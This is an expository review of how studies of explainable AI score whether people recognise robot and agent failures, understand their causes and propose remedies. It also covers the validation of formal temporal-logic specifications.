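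A participant can mark a feature correctly without knowing what it does. For example, they may mark "colour" without knowing which animal the classifier associates with red. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) describes an earlier study that also asked for a feature's marginal effect, meaning how the prediction changes as that feature changes. Neither question tests understanding well if the display is a heatmap or a ranked list of features, because participants can read the important features directly from it.

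Participants can instead name a change that would alter the outcome. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), they change an attribute of the input, and the answer counts as correct if the AI's prediction changes. Researchers can check this by running the AI, without interpreting a written answer. But a drastic change will often work whether or not the participant understands why. For example, "If there had been nobody on the pavement" is a correct answer for every close pass. Asking for the smallest sufficient change, or allowing changes to only one attribute, makes the answer more informative. Participants can also answer correctly by repeating the display if it says "would have stopped if the sensor had been clean". In a related format for formal specifications, people give an example trajectory as evidence that a specification permits bad behaviour.

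In some studies, the researchers choose the change and participants predict its effect. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) uses this design before and after participants see explanations, with examples chosen so that participants couldn't succeed just by guessing each one's true label. The instructions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) address a similar problem by telling participants to predict the answer of "the robot" rather than give their own opinion. Both precautions stop knowledge of the subject from being mistaken for knowledge of the system. However, participants can still predict an outcome without knowing what it depends on.

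Asking participants to propose a repair is the format closest to a developer's work. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), participants watched 12 videos of a robot failing at a task. After each video, they named the action that led to the failure and suggested a solution, and the researchers scored the two answers separately. Naming the action shows that a participant knows where the plan failed. A good solution suggests that they also know what went wrong there, but generic advice such as "clean the sensors" will sometimes be right by luck. A repair can also work for a reason the participant hasn't thought of. And if the display reads "left sensor blocked", participants hardly need to work out what to fix.

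### Measures for agents that act step by step

An agent that takes hundreds of actions in pursuit of a goal can be understood at several scales, whereas a single classification has only one outcome to explain. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) collects measures for people who debug such agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, as defined by a reward function. The paper's running example is a small game in which the agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons.

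| Measure | What is scored | Advantages they list | Faults they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicting the agent's next action or actions | Easy to verify; suits any environment | Hard to use with very many or continuous actions; may be easy to guess; explains little over long periods |
| Goal | Picking the agent's overall goal from a list | Easy to measure; holds up when the environment varies | Needs several reward functions, each with a description and a trained agent |
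| Sub-goal | Predicting the agent's next intermediate goal | Explains a lot over long periods | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Identifying what must change for the agent to act differently | Easy to verify; suits any environment | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing |
| Time taken | How long participants take to answer | Easy to measure | Very noisy |

The next-action measure tests only prediction. A participant may have noticed that the soldier usually moves north in this part of the map without knowing that he does so to reach a farmer.

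The goal measure comes closest to testing an explanation, because "he is protecting the farmer" is a reason for moving north. But the participant picks this reason from a list, and a list that includes dying as soon as possible may be easy to narrow down. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a study of this kind, with a separate agent trained for each goal in the same environment. The number of options therefore depends on how many agents the researchers are willing to train.

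Sub-goals are harder to classify. "He wants to cross the bridge" explains the soldier's current action if he is already walking towards the bridge, but it is a prediction if he has not set off yet. The counterfactual measure tests part of an explanation, since a participant who says that moving the farmer closer would change the soldier's action has found something the action depends on. The time taken doesn't test the ability to explain or to predict, but Gyevnar and Towers suggest recording it with the other measures as a rough indication of how much mental effort a display requires. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, decided against using speed because they wanted participants to think slowly and thought it would penalise people who study all the information before answering.

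Gyevnar and Towers point out that most of these measures restrict what a display may contain. A display can't include the next action if participants must predict it, or the whole goal if they must identify it. Displays that show counterfactuals often give away the answer to a counterfactual question. A researcher could therefore make a display worse for its real users to make it testable. Sub-goal questions avoid much of this problem, because a display can include the next action and the final goal without revealing the sub-goal between them.

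### Partial credit

A failure can have several causes, and a participant may find only some of them. Suppose that three things contributed to a close pass: mud on the sensor, a parked van that narrowed the pavement, and a speed setting that was too high. The company gives reviewers a list of six possible causes and lets them tick as many as they like. Precision is the share of ticked causes that are correct. Recall is the share of correct causes that the reviewer ticked. F1 combines them:

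F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Causes ticked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mud and low battery | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| All six | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The reviewer who ticked everything has the highest F1, although she may know nothing about the robot. Her score would fall to 0.40 if the list had 12 causes with the same three correct. Researchers can guard against this by limiting the number of ticks or by reporting the score for ticking every box.

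Predictions can also be partly right. A participant who predicts the move an agent ranked second has surely understood more than one who predicts the move it ranked thirtieth. Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 participants predict four moves by an agent playing an enlarged version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares. When they marked each prediction only as right or wrong, almost everyone got the same result on any given prediction. The numbers of participants who were correct were 10, 3, 3 and 80, which left little room for one type of explanation to do better than another.

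Their measures use the agent's own evaluation of each square, which is its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. If V is this value, R is a square's rank, a is the agent's move and p is the participant's prediction, then

- loss in value = V(a) − V(p)
- loss in rank = |R(a) − R(p)|

For the first prediction, the agent valued its best square at 0.2118 and the next best at 0.2009. For the second, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. A participant who picked the second-best square would have a loss in rank of 1 both times, but the loss in value would be 0.0109 for the first prediction and 0.0427 for the second, because the agent's values for the two squares were much closer in the first.

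Koujalgi and colleagues also turned the ranks into school grades, with an A for any of the agent's top four squares and an F for rank 17 or worse. They scored groups with a modified form of rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. For this, they counted a group's predictions as votes and compared the resulting order of squares with the agent's. The standard formula gave only 0.57 to a group in which every participant was right, so they changed it to give that group a 1.

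The new measures brought only small gains. They showed one statistically significant difference between groups, where right-or-wrong marking had shown none. In a second dataset, from a game with only four possible actions, neither method showed a significant difference. The gains were small partly because participants tended to make the same mistake. On the second prediction, 61.6% chose the same wrong square, which earned them an A under the new measures. The question had been too hard to separate the groups under right-or-wrong marking, and with so many A grades it was now too easy.

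In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues tested two versions of an agent's explanations on 69 participants, who made 17 predictions each. Scoring the predictions by loss in value showed visible differences between the versions on six predictions, while marking them right or wrong showed a difference on only one. The newer version listed the agent's top five options for its previous move. This list was a good guide while the game continued as before, but it misled people when the game changed direction. Participants also wrote about how the AI worked, and the researchers scored these comments separately with a rubric.

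Researchers needed a separate score for explanations because the agent assigns values to moves, not to explanations of them, so loss in value can't be applied directly to a reason. They could build a similar measure for reasons if they knew how strongly each feature affected the outcome. In the classifier study by Sixt and colleagues, for example, a participant who named colour as the most important attribute would be wrong, but much closer than one who named the background.

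### Scoring the display, or what people learned from it

The Explanation Scorecard has no participants to score. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, designed it to rate how far a displayed explanation supports a user's efforts to make sense of an AI system. It has seven levels, illustrated here with the delivery robot:

| Level | What the display offers | Example |
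|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the system looked at | Boxes around the objects the robot detected |
| 2. Instances of success | Cases it got right | Clips in which it kept its distance |
| 3. Instances of failure | Cases it got wrong | Clips in which it came too close |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | The planner's rule for choosing a path |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | "Left sensor blocked" |
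| 6. Exploration | A way to vary cases and compare results | A tool for moving the pedestrian to see how the path changes |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | Feedback that improves both the system and the user's mental model | The reviewer corrects an explanation, and the system revises later ones |

A display receives the highest level it reaches, even if it skips some lower ones. Hoffman and colleagues applied the scale to 34 systems and found that many reached only the low levels. The first two raters agreed on only about half the systems. After several rounds of discussion and changes to the definitions, three raters agreed on all of them. Raters who had not taken part in those discussions might well disagree, so the final agreement isn't evidence that the scale is reliable.

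The scale can't replace a test of participants. A level 5 display states the cause of the failure, which makes such a test harder to interpret.

Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *How informative is your XAI?*, propose to score what people learn. In their Information Power task, people who know nothing about nuclear power run a simulated plant. They can ask an AI adviser what it would do and why, but they have to take every action themselves. Afterwards they run the plant without help and take a test, which can include what-if questions about new situations. The researchers count how many of the plant's rules each person has learned. For person i,

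IPᵢ = a × Σⱼ γⱼ × (rules learned about feature j / all rules about feature j)

Here a is the AI's accuracy and γⱼ is the weight of feature j, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose the only two features, pressure and water, have equal weights, and a participant learns three of the four rules about pressure and one of the two about water. If the AI's accuracy is 0.9, the participant's score is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56. The average score over all participants is the system's Information Power.

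This method comes closer to measuring explanation accuracy than the Scorecard does, but it scores knowledge of the plant's rules, and the AI might follow different ones. Matarese and colleagues assume that an AI that has mastered the task will act in line with the rules. If the AI had learned to depart from them, a participant who correctly described what it does would get no credit. People may also learn the rules by pressing buttons and watching what happens, so a fair test of the explanations would need a comparison group that works without them. The method requires novices, a deterministic system and a display that can answer questions. The paper includes a working simulation but no results from participants.

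### Who decides what the right answer is

All of these scores except the time taken and the Scorecard level require a reference answer, which participants may reasonably reject. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), a video shows a robot putting a reusable thermos in the rubbish and leaving a disposable plastic bottle on the table. The researchers had labelled this a mistake, but 42% of participants thought the robot had succeeded. They may have missed something, or they may not have known which object the robot was meant to throw away, in which case marking them wrong would treat an unclear task as a failure of understanding.

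Researchers can score explanations more reliably when they create the cause of the behaviour themselves. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the researchers classified the curves with a rule they had written instead of a real AI, and generated the data from that rule, so they knew the correct answer exactly. With a trained model, researchers have to find out what it relies on, and the result can depend on the method. Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped. Changing the block shape, which they had deliberately linked to the class, flipped 3.9% of decisions. Changing how far the animal's body bent, which had no link to the class, flipped 3.6%. Only a second measure, a linear fit, separated the two. It explained about 31% of the variation in the classifier's output when the shape changed, and none when the bending changed.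 With flip counts alone, the researchers would have had little basis for marking "shape" right and "bending" wrong.

For a real accident there may be no planted cause, so the reference answer comes from experts, who can agree on the facts and still give different explanations. One engineer might say that the sensor was muddy, another that nobody had cleaned it for a week, and a third that the planner should slow down when a sensor stops responding. All three could be right, but if the company's reference answer is "muddy sensor", a reviewer who gives the third answer loses a mark for what may be the most useful explanation.

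The simplest remedy is to have several experts explain each case independently, and to accept any answer that matches one of the reasons they agree are sound. The company could also ask a narrower question, such as which part of the robot failed. If it has a simulator, it can test a proposed cause by removing it and replaying the scene. This test can reject a true cause when another cause would have been enough on its own. For example, if the mud and a software delay would each have led to the close pass, removing only one changes nothing, so the company would also have to try removing both.

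Participants will still give sound reasons that no expert thought of. Researchers can add these to the codebook, provided that whoever approves each addition doesn't know which display the participant used, and that the researchers then re-mark every earlier answer under the new rule. Dropping the clips on which experts disagree is easier, but the remaining clips will be those with the most obvious causes, and reviewers will probably do better on them than they would at work.

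## Do people who recognise a robot's failure also know its cause?

The few experiments that score the two separately suggest that people who recognise a robot's failure do not reliably know its cause. In one, people who knew only which action had failed chose fewer correct remedies than people who also knew why. In another, one group corrected about twice as many errors in a plan for a team of robots as a second group did, but was no better at judging whether any errors were left. These experiments are small, and several tell participants that the robot has failed, so those do not measure whether people would have noticed the failure themselves.

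### The failed action, its cause and its remedy

*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) recruited 45 participants online and asked them for the failed action and a remedy after each of 12 videos. Participants watched a simulated one-armed robot try to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and saw it succeed three times before the failures began. One group received no explanation. A second received an action-based explanation, which gave only the failed action, for example that the robot could not move its arm to the object. A third received a context-based explanation, which also gave the cause, for example that the object was too far away.

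The action-based explanation was the same when the failure happened because other objects stood too close to the robot's target object. The study's six causes formed three pairs, each sharing one action-based explanation, so participants given that explanation had only the video to help them choose between two causes.

Both groups that received an explanation did significantly better on both questions than the group that received none. But the context-based group chose significantly more correct remedies than the action-based group. Participants' ratings would not have shown this, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how confident they were about the failed action or how difficult they found it to think of a remedy. Naming the action was also an easy test for both groups, since the explanations more or less stated it.

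In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), the same researchers, Das, Banerjee and Chernova, then asked 70 participants to give the cause of each failure and a remedy. Participants diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with whatever explanation their group received. One group again received none. The other four were always told which action had failed, and some were also told the cause, the last action the robot had completed, or both. The researchers measured how much each participant's F1 score improved from the first stage to the second.

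Participants whose explanations included the cause improved significantly more at identifying causes than those who received no explanation or one that covered only actions. For remedies, their only significant advantage was over participants who received no explanation. Adding the last completed action to explanations had a significant overall effect on identifying causes (p = .04) but not remedies (p = .25).

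Each failure in this study had one cause and one remedy, so anyone who knew the cause should have found the remedy easy to work out. Perhaps people could not always do this, since a layperson may learn that a robot's controller has failed without knowing what to do about it. But each condition had only 13 to 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement on remedies. Finding a significant gain on causes but not on remedies also doesn't establish that the two gains differ.

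The results also depended on whether participants could see the problem. Some failures were external, such as an object out of reach, while others were internal faults in hardware or software that left no visible trace. Compared with no explanation, the fullest explanation improved participants' answers about both causes and remedies for internal failures, but significantly improved only their answers about causes for external ones.

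In a second experiment with 41 participants, a neural network trained on simulations of the kitchen generated the explanations for failures in an office. People who read them improved significantly more at identifying causes than people with no explanation, but their advantage on remedies just missed significance (p = .060). Das and colleagues conclude that the network's explanations are as effective as handwritten ones because the two groups did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence with only 12 to 15 people per group.

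A display that gives the wrong cause helps clarify what these scores measure. In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021) showed 90 people images of a robot that could not pick up an object. The participants first diagnosed 16 failures without explanations. They were then split into six groups of 15 and diagnosed 16 different failures. The new explanations came from a scene graph, which records the objects in an image, their properties and their relationships. For example, the new system could report that a credit card was underneath a newspaper, where the earlier context-based system would report that it was "occluded".

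Some failures had nothing to do with position, such as when the robot could not pick up a vase because it was fragile. The context-based system could report only certain problems of position, so it could not give the true cause of these failures, and its explanations made participants worse at identifying them. Participants seem to have relied on the system's explanation even when it was wrong. Their correct answers in other cases may therefore partly reflect having read the explanation rather than an ability to diagnose the robot.

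The scene graph also produced a lot of irrelevant detail. Two groups saw every relation involving the object, and two saw only those that a ranking algorithm selected as relevant to the failure. In each pair, one group's explanations came from the network and the other's from correct descriptions of the scene. Both groups with ranked explanations improved significantly more at identifying causes than the groups given no explanation, context-based explanations or full lists. The results for suggesting remedies were mostly similar. But for failures with a single spatial cause, only the ranked explanations based on correct descriptions significantly improved remedies. People who read the network's ranked explanations got better at identifying these causes, but not significantly better at suggesting remedies.

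When a failure had several causes, every group improved in the second stage, including the group without explanations. Das and Chernova suggest that the later scenes may have been easier. Participants may also have learned to tick more boxes, which could have raised their scores because the researchers scored these failures by recall alone.

### Repairing a plan without knowing whether it is right

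In those studies, better knowledge of the cause usually went with better remedies. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, found a different pattern when they asked people to judge a whole plan. Their 22 participants reviewed plans for four robots (an ambulance, a dump truck and two fire engines) that had to clear debris, rescue people and defuse a bomb. Software assigned the tasks using data on each robot's abilities and speed and on what each task required. The researchers put five errors into the data for four of the six scenarios.

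Participants first said whether the plan was sound. If they thought it wasn't, they could ask why a particular robot did not have a particular task. The software then worked out the alternative plan and compared it with the original. Half of the participants received the CE-MRS explanations, which gave the relevant abilities, requirements and differences in time. The other half received tables from an earlier method called CMAoE. Both groups could then correct the data, and finished by saying either that everything was correct or that errors remained that they couldn't fix.

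| | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Original data judged correctly, before explanations | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Errors corrected | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary changes, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Final data judged correctly | 18.2% | 22.7% |

In these results, better repair did not go with better identification. The scores in the first row cannot reflect any effect of the explanations, because participants had not seen them yet. Those scores are also less impressive than they look, since four of the six scenarios contained errors and a participant who called every plan faulty would have scored 66.7%.

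The scores in the last row, near 20%, are more surprising. At least one error remained in 75% of the faulty scenarios with CE-MRS and in all of them with CMAoE, so always answering that errors remained would have scored far higher than either group did. The low scores suggest that participants usually thought they had finished when they had not. This doesn't show that the explanations made them worse at judging plans, because the two judgements were about different data, and a set with one error left is probably harder to recognise as faulty than a set with five.

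A participant who can correct an error by finding one wrong entry may still not know whether every other entry is right, which they would need to know to declare the data correct. Similarly, a reviewer of delivery robots might find mud on a sensor and order a clean without noticing that somebody had also set the speed too high.

Wrong entries made these plans faulty, so each correction is fairly good evidence that a participant had found a cause. However, the two groups did not have the same chance to find the errors. For some errors in abilities and requirements, CE-MRS displayed the relevant entries, while CMAoE reported only that the participant's alternative could not run. CE-MRS users corrected significantly more errors of both these types. For errors in speed, where CMAoE did produce a comparison, the groups did not differ significantly. Much of the overall gap may therefore reflect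 what participants could see. Every participant had one of the two displays, so the study did not measure how many errors people would have found without either.

### What a successful repair is evidence of

Participants could correct the errors without knowing which entries were wrong by changing all of them. Schneider and colleagues made this harder by requiring participants to change each value individually. They also counted unnecessary changes, which would show whether anyone had tried it. The CE-MRS group made few unnecessary changes, which suggests that its members usually knew which entry was wrong before they changed it.

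Other researchers have judged repairs by the agent's later performance. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), participants reported decisions by a learned agent that they considered abnormal. The researchers calculated the share of abnormal decisions that participants found and the share of their reports that were mistaken. They also altered the reported decisions and measured how the agent's performance changed. The change shows whether participants had found decisions that affected performance. But a participant could do well by identifying bad decisions without knowing what was wrong with them.

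*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a stricter test. A language model reviews a software agent's failed run and must name one step and the action the agent should have taken there. The evaluators restore the situation just before that step, substitute the new action and let the agent continue alone. They repeat this several times, and the score is the share of replays in which the agent completes its task.

Researchers who work with simulated robots could score people's remedies in the same way, without a list of approved answers. They would still have to ask about the cause separately. For example, if a box hides the milk carton, a participant might send the robot to fetch another carton from the fridge. The robot would complete its task, but the participant may not have realised that the first carton was behind the box.

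### When the question gives the class away

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked people first to classify a robot's behaviour and then to choose a reason. They wrote short descriptions of robots in five settings, including a search-and-rescue mission and a shipping port, and gave each setting to 20 people. A yes-or-no question asked whether the behaviour was of a certain type. It might be what an observer would expect, make the robot's goal clear, make the rest of its plan clear, or hide its goal. The next question asked why and offered three reasons. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over the five settings:

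| Type of behaviour | Yes or no | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by the observer | 44% | 76% |
| Makes the goal clear | 80% | 72% |
| Makes the rest of the plan clear | 83% | 62% |
| Hides the goal | 75% | 78% |

In the first row, people seem able to explain a class they fail to recognise, largely because of how the questions were worded. In one description, the robot tucks in its arms and crouches before it carries a block to another place. Only 30% of participants gave the reference answer, that they would find this unexpected. Participants were then told that an observer would not expect the plan, and when asked why, 85% chose the tucked arms. The other two options were that picking up the block seemed unnecessary, although moving it was the robot's goal, and that no plan is ever expected. Someone who saw nothing odd about the robot could still have picked the right answer by elimination.

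The reference answer is also doubtful. The first question asked participants to imagine themselves as the observer and say whether *they* would find the plan expected. Fourteen of the 20 said they would, and it is hard to see in what sense they were wrong.

The third row is better evidence that people can recognise a class without knowing the reason, because the wording of the second question should have helped them. In the shipping-port setting, 16 of the 20 participants (80%) said correctly that the robot's behaviour made the rest of its plan clear, but only 6 (30%) chose the right reason, no better than expected from guessing among the three options. At least ten participants must therefore have recognised the behaviour but chosen a wrong reason. The sample is too small to say much more, since the true rate of choosing the right reason could plausibly be anything from about 12% to 54%.

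Verma and colleagues also filmed a real robot picking up a block and stepping to the left, which made its destination clear. Of 20 new participants, 90% recognised this and 85% chose the correct reason. Scores were identical for a written version of the same scene, so reading about the robot instead of watching it may not have mattered much, at least for a manoeuvre this simple.

### Finding a fault without being told where it is

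A developer usually has to find the faulty decision before anyone can ask what caused it. Researchers at Oregon State University studied how people do this with an agent that plays a strategy game. At first they let participants explore the agent's decisions however they liked, and success varied widely between them, according to AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022). Alan Fern, a computer scientist on the project, took this as a sign that people need a structured process.

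The group borrowed a method from the armed forces, which use after-action reviews to work out what happened in a mission and why. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method for agents that make a sequence of decisions. In later work by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants reported that it helped them organise their thoughts. *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues) then studied whether it helps people locate an agent's bugs, so that they can decide when to rely on the agent. According to Oregon State University, participants who used a structured review found far more bugs, and did so more consistently.

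That is the university's account of its own research. A count of bugs measures only identification, and researchers would also have to score participants' descriptions to find out whether they knew what was wrong. One result from Dodge and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. Some of their participants used the displayed explanations to show that the agent's predictions were false. Fern gives the example of an agent that predicts damaged bases can be repaired when the game does not allow it. Someone who spots this has found a false prediction that could account for many bad moves, which is more useful than a list of the moves.

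The five developers in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) diagnosed a faulty decision and proposed a remedy. All had helped build or design the agent. They searched games it had lost for moments when its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. At one of these, they found that the agent had not fully learned some of the game's basic constraints. They suggested more training on situations in which its bases were nearly destroyed, which had become rare late in training because the agent usually won. Their diagnosis is plausible, but to test it they would have to retrain the agent this way and see whether the mistake disappears.

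Less expert participants can also say how they would test their own explanations. After picking the trigger of a fault from a list, the 13 graduate students in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* described in their own words how the agent's behaviour changed. For a second agent, they watched two videos that contained both the trigger and the change, proposed hypotheses, and said how they would use the system to confirm or refute each one. The second task is useful because a participant who has only noticed a coincidence may struggle to say what would count against it. But eight students used one explanation system and five used the other, so the study is much better evidence of how people search for a cause than of which system helps them more.

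### Failures chosen for the experiment

Researchers often choose faults to suit the test. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants had to say which of two agents playing the arcade game *Space Invaders* was flawed. The researchers first tried hiding half of the screen from an agent, but it then played only in the half it could see. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. When they hid the enemies, they couldn't train an agent that played well. They settled on hiding the agent's own ship.

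This fault suited the experiment because people could not detect it by watching the agents play, so any success had to come mainly from the displayed explanations. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about more obvious faults. A single correct choice between two agents also does little to show that a participant could tell them apart, let alone that they knew the flawed one could not see its own ship.

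The choice of participants also affects the answer. In their first 2021 experiment, Das and colleagues recruited 80 people and excluded the ten who diagnosed all six initial failures correctly, assuming they were not novices. This was reasonable for a study of whether explanations help novices, but it left out the one in eight recruits who needed no explanation. The results from the remaining 70 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often people in general know why a robot has failed.

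These participants also did not have to recognise a failure, because every scene they diagnosed contained one. In real use, people can miss the failure itself. Many viewers of the robot that threw away a reusable thermos thought it had succeeded, and people who think nothing is wrong have no reason to look for a cause. An experiment that mixed successes with failures, and asked participants to classify each scene before explaining it, would show how many people do not notice the failure.

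## Can people show why a formal specification permits bad behaviour?

A formal specification states in mathematical logic which behaviours a system may produce. Two experiments from MIT Lincoln Laboratory mixed faulty specifications with sound ones, so participants had to recognise a fault before they could explain it. In the first, participants usually failed to notice when a specification allowed a robot to lose a simple game. In the second, requiring participants to produce examples of the robot's behaviour made them slower and did not significantly improve their judgements. An example of losing behaviour is still useful for research on explanation, because software can check it and nobody has to interpret a written answer.

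### What a specification allows

Suppose that a robot moves around a grid of squares. It starts in column 1, row 2, and its goal is in column 6, row 2. An opponent stands still in column 4, row 4. The robot wins if it reaches the goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of the opponent. An engineer restricts its movements with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), the language of the earlier half-metre rule:

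◇[0,30] (x = 6 ∧ y = 2) ∧ □[0,30] (y ≤ 3)

Here x is the robot's column, y is its row, and ∧ means "and". The formula means that the robot is in column 6 and row 2 at some moment from time 0 to time 30, and in row 3 or below at every moment in that period. Many papers write F (finally) instead of ◇ and G (globally) instead of □.

A trajectory is the robot's path over time. If the robot moves straight along row 2, it obeys the specification and wins. But the specification also allows it to step up to column 4, row 3, right next to the opponent, and lose. A specification is valid only if the robot wins on every trajectory that obeys it, so this one is invalid. Changing the 3 in the specification to a 2 would make it valid, because the robot would then always stay at least two rows below the opponent.

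Engineers call this kind of judgement "validation". Software can often prove that a system follows a specification, but it can't check whether the specification captures what the user wants unless somebody has written that down in logic too. In both experiments, winning the game represents what the user wants, so the researchers have an exact reference answer.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) first looked for evidence that people can show why a formal specification permits bad behaviour. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, but no paper had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being interpretable to humans.

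### Less accurate than always answering "valid"

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops such specifications. Participants learned the notation, practised, and judged 30 specifications each. In this game the robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. For each specification, participants chose one of three answers: it was valid, it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or it was invalid because it allowed plans that lost the game.

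On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is above the 33% expected from choosing at random among three answers, but below the 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid.

The three answers also make this score stricter than identification accuracy and more like a joint score, because a participant who called a specification invalid for the wrong reason got no credit. However, the reason participants had to identify is very general, and a participant could correctly answer that the specification allowed losing plans without having found one.

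Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to explain the low scores. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. They tended to prefer the English text, even though it did not make them significantly more accurate. Longer or more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, but even the longest were short. Siu compared those to a paragraph of text, which is much shorter than the rules of a real system.

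Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (correlation 0.28), but the 13 most familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods often use specifications for other purposes and may have little practice in checking them by hand.

The largest differences came from the specifications. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong significantly more often than right when it allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the grid example, they would notice the route along row 2, answer "valid", and never consider row 3.

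Data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of linear temporal logic (LTL), show signs of the same tendency. LTL is a related language for conditions that are true or false at each step. Students and researchers who knew some LTL judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They were more accurate than Siu's participants, as one might expect with only two possible answers and one sequence to consider. Siu and colleagues reanalysed three rounds of this study and found that correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except one round's sequences that did *not* satisfy the formula.

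### Separating ability from bias

A tendency to answer "valid" can hide how well a person tells valid specifications from invalid ones. Signal detection theory separates the two. It uses a participant's hit rate, here the share of valid specifications she calls "valid", and her false-alarm rate, the share of invalid ones she calls "valid". Her sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

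where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell the two kinds apart at all. Someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% would have a d′ of about 2.

Take an invented participant who calls 80% of valid specifications and 70% of invalid ones "valid". If half of the specifications are valid, her accuracy is (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%. Her sensitivity is

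d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.70) ≈ 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32

The same two numbers give a measure of her bias:

c = −½ × (0.84 + 0.52) ≈ −0.68

A c of 0 would mean no preference for either answer, and a negative value here means that she leans towards "valid".

Without this bias, but with the same d′, she would call about 56% of valid specifications and 44% of invalid ones "valid". Her accuracy would rise by only one point, to 56%, because she can hardly tell the two kinds apart. But she would miss 44% of the invalid specifications instead of 70%, which matters a great deal if the robot is about to use them.

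Accuracy also depends on the proportion of specifications that are valid. If 90% were valid, she would score 75% with the same hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′. An employer who saw only that score might think she was a competent checker.

Low sensitivity probably also needs a different remedy from bias. Warning someone that many specifications are faulty might make them answer "invalid" more often, but it wouldn't teach them to recognise which ones are faulty. The calculation assumes that the evidence varies equally for valid and invalid specifications and that there are only two answers, so anyone applying it to Siu's experiment would first have to combine the two "invalid" answers.

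### Asking participants for examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would judge specifications better if they had to work through examples. Their game had the same rules as the grid example above, and the specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. Fifty-five people completed the study, each answering "valid" or "invalid" to ten problems.

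Before answering "valid", participants in two of the groups had to supply three trajectories that obeyed the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to supply one that obeyed it and lost. In one of these groups, software checked each trajectory against the specification and rejected any that broke it. The control group only gave answers.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
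|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories, automatic feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between them, although the groups that supplied trajectories spent about twice as long on the task.

The paper and its preprint both report F(2, 42) = 0.0804 and p = .453 for the comparison of accuracy, but this F and p cannot both be right. That F would give a p of about .92, whereas an F of about 0.80 would fit the published p, so the decimal point was probably misplaced. The 42 degrees of freedom are also too high, since the paper's exclusions leave 43 people, and three groups of that total size would give 40. Correcting these errors would not make the difference in accuracy significant.

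However, the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. After Hurley and colleagues excluded four people who had thought aloud and eight who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 members. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true effect of trajectories with feedback could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points worse than the control group to 16 points better. The scoring also put the feedback group at a slight disadvantage. After three rejected trajectories in a row, its members could give up on a problem and guess. Hurley and colleagues marked all of these guesses wrong, but they counted lucky guesses in the control group as correct.

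Accuracy did not depend significantly on whether a specification was valid, so the bias towards "valid" did not clearly reappear. The different game, the different wording or the simpler choice of answers may explain this. Because of these differences, the rise in accuracy from 45% in Siu's experiment to 65% overall in this one is not good evidence of progress.

### Why a losing trajectory proves more than three winning ones

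The two verdicts require different kinds of evidence:

- **Valid:** every trajectory that obeys the specification wins.
- **Invalid:** at least one trajectory that obeys the specification loses.

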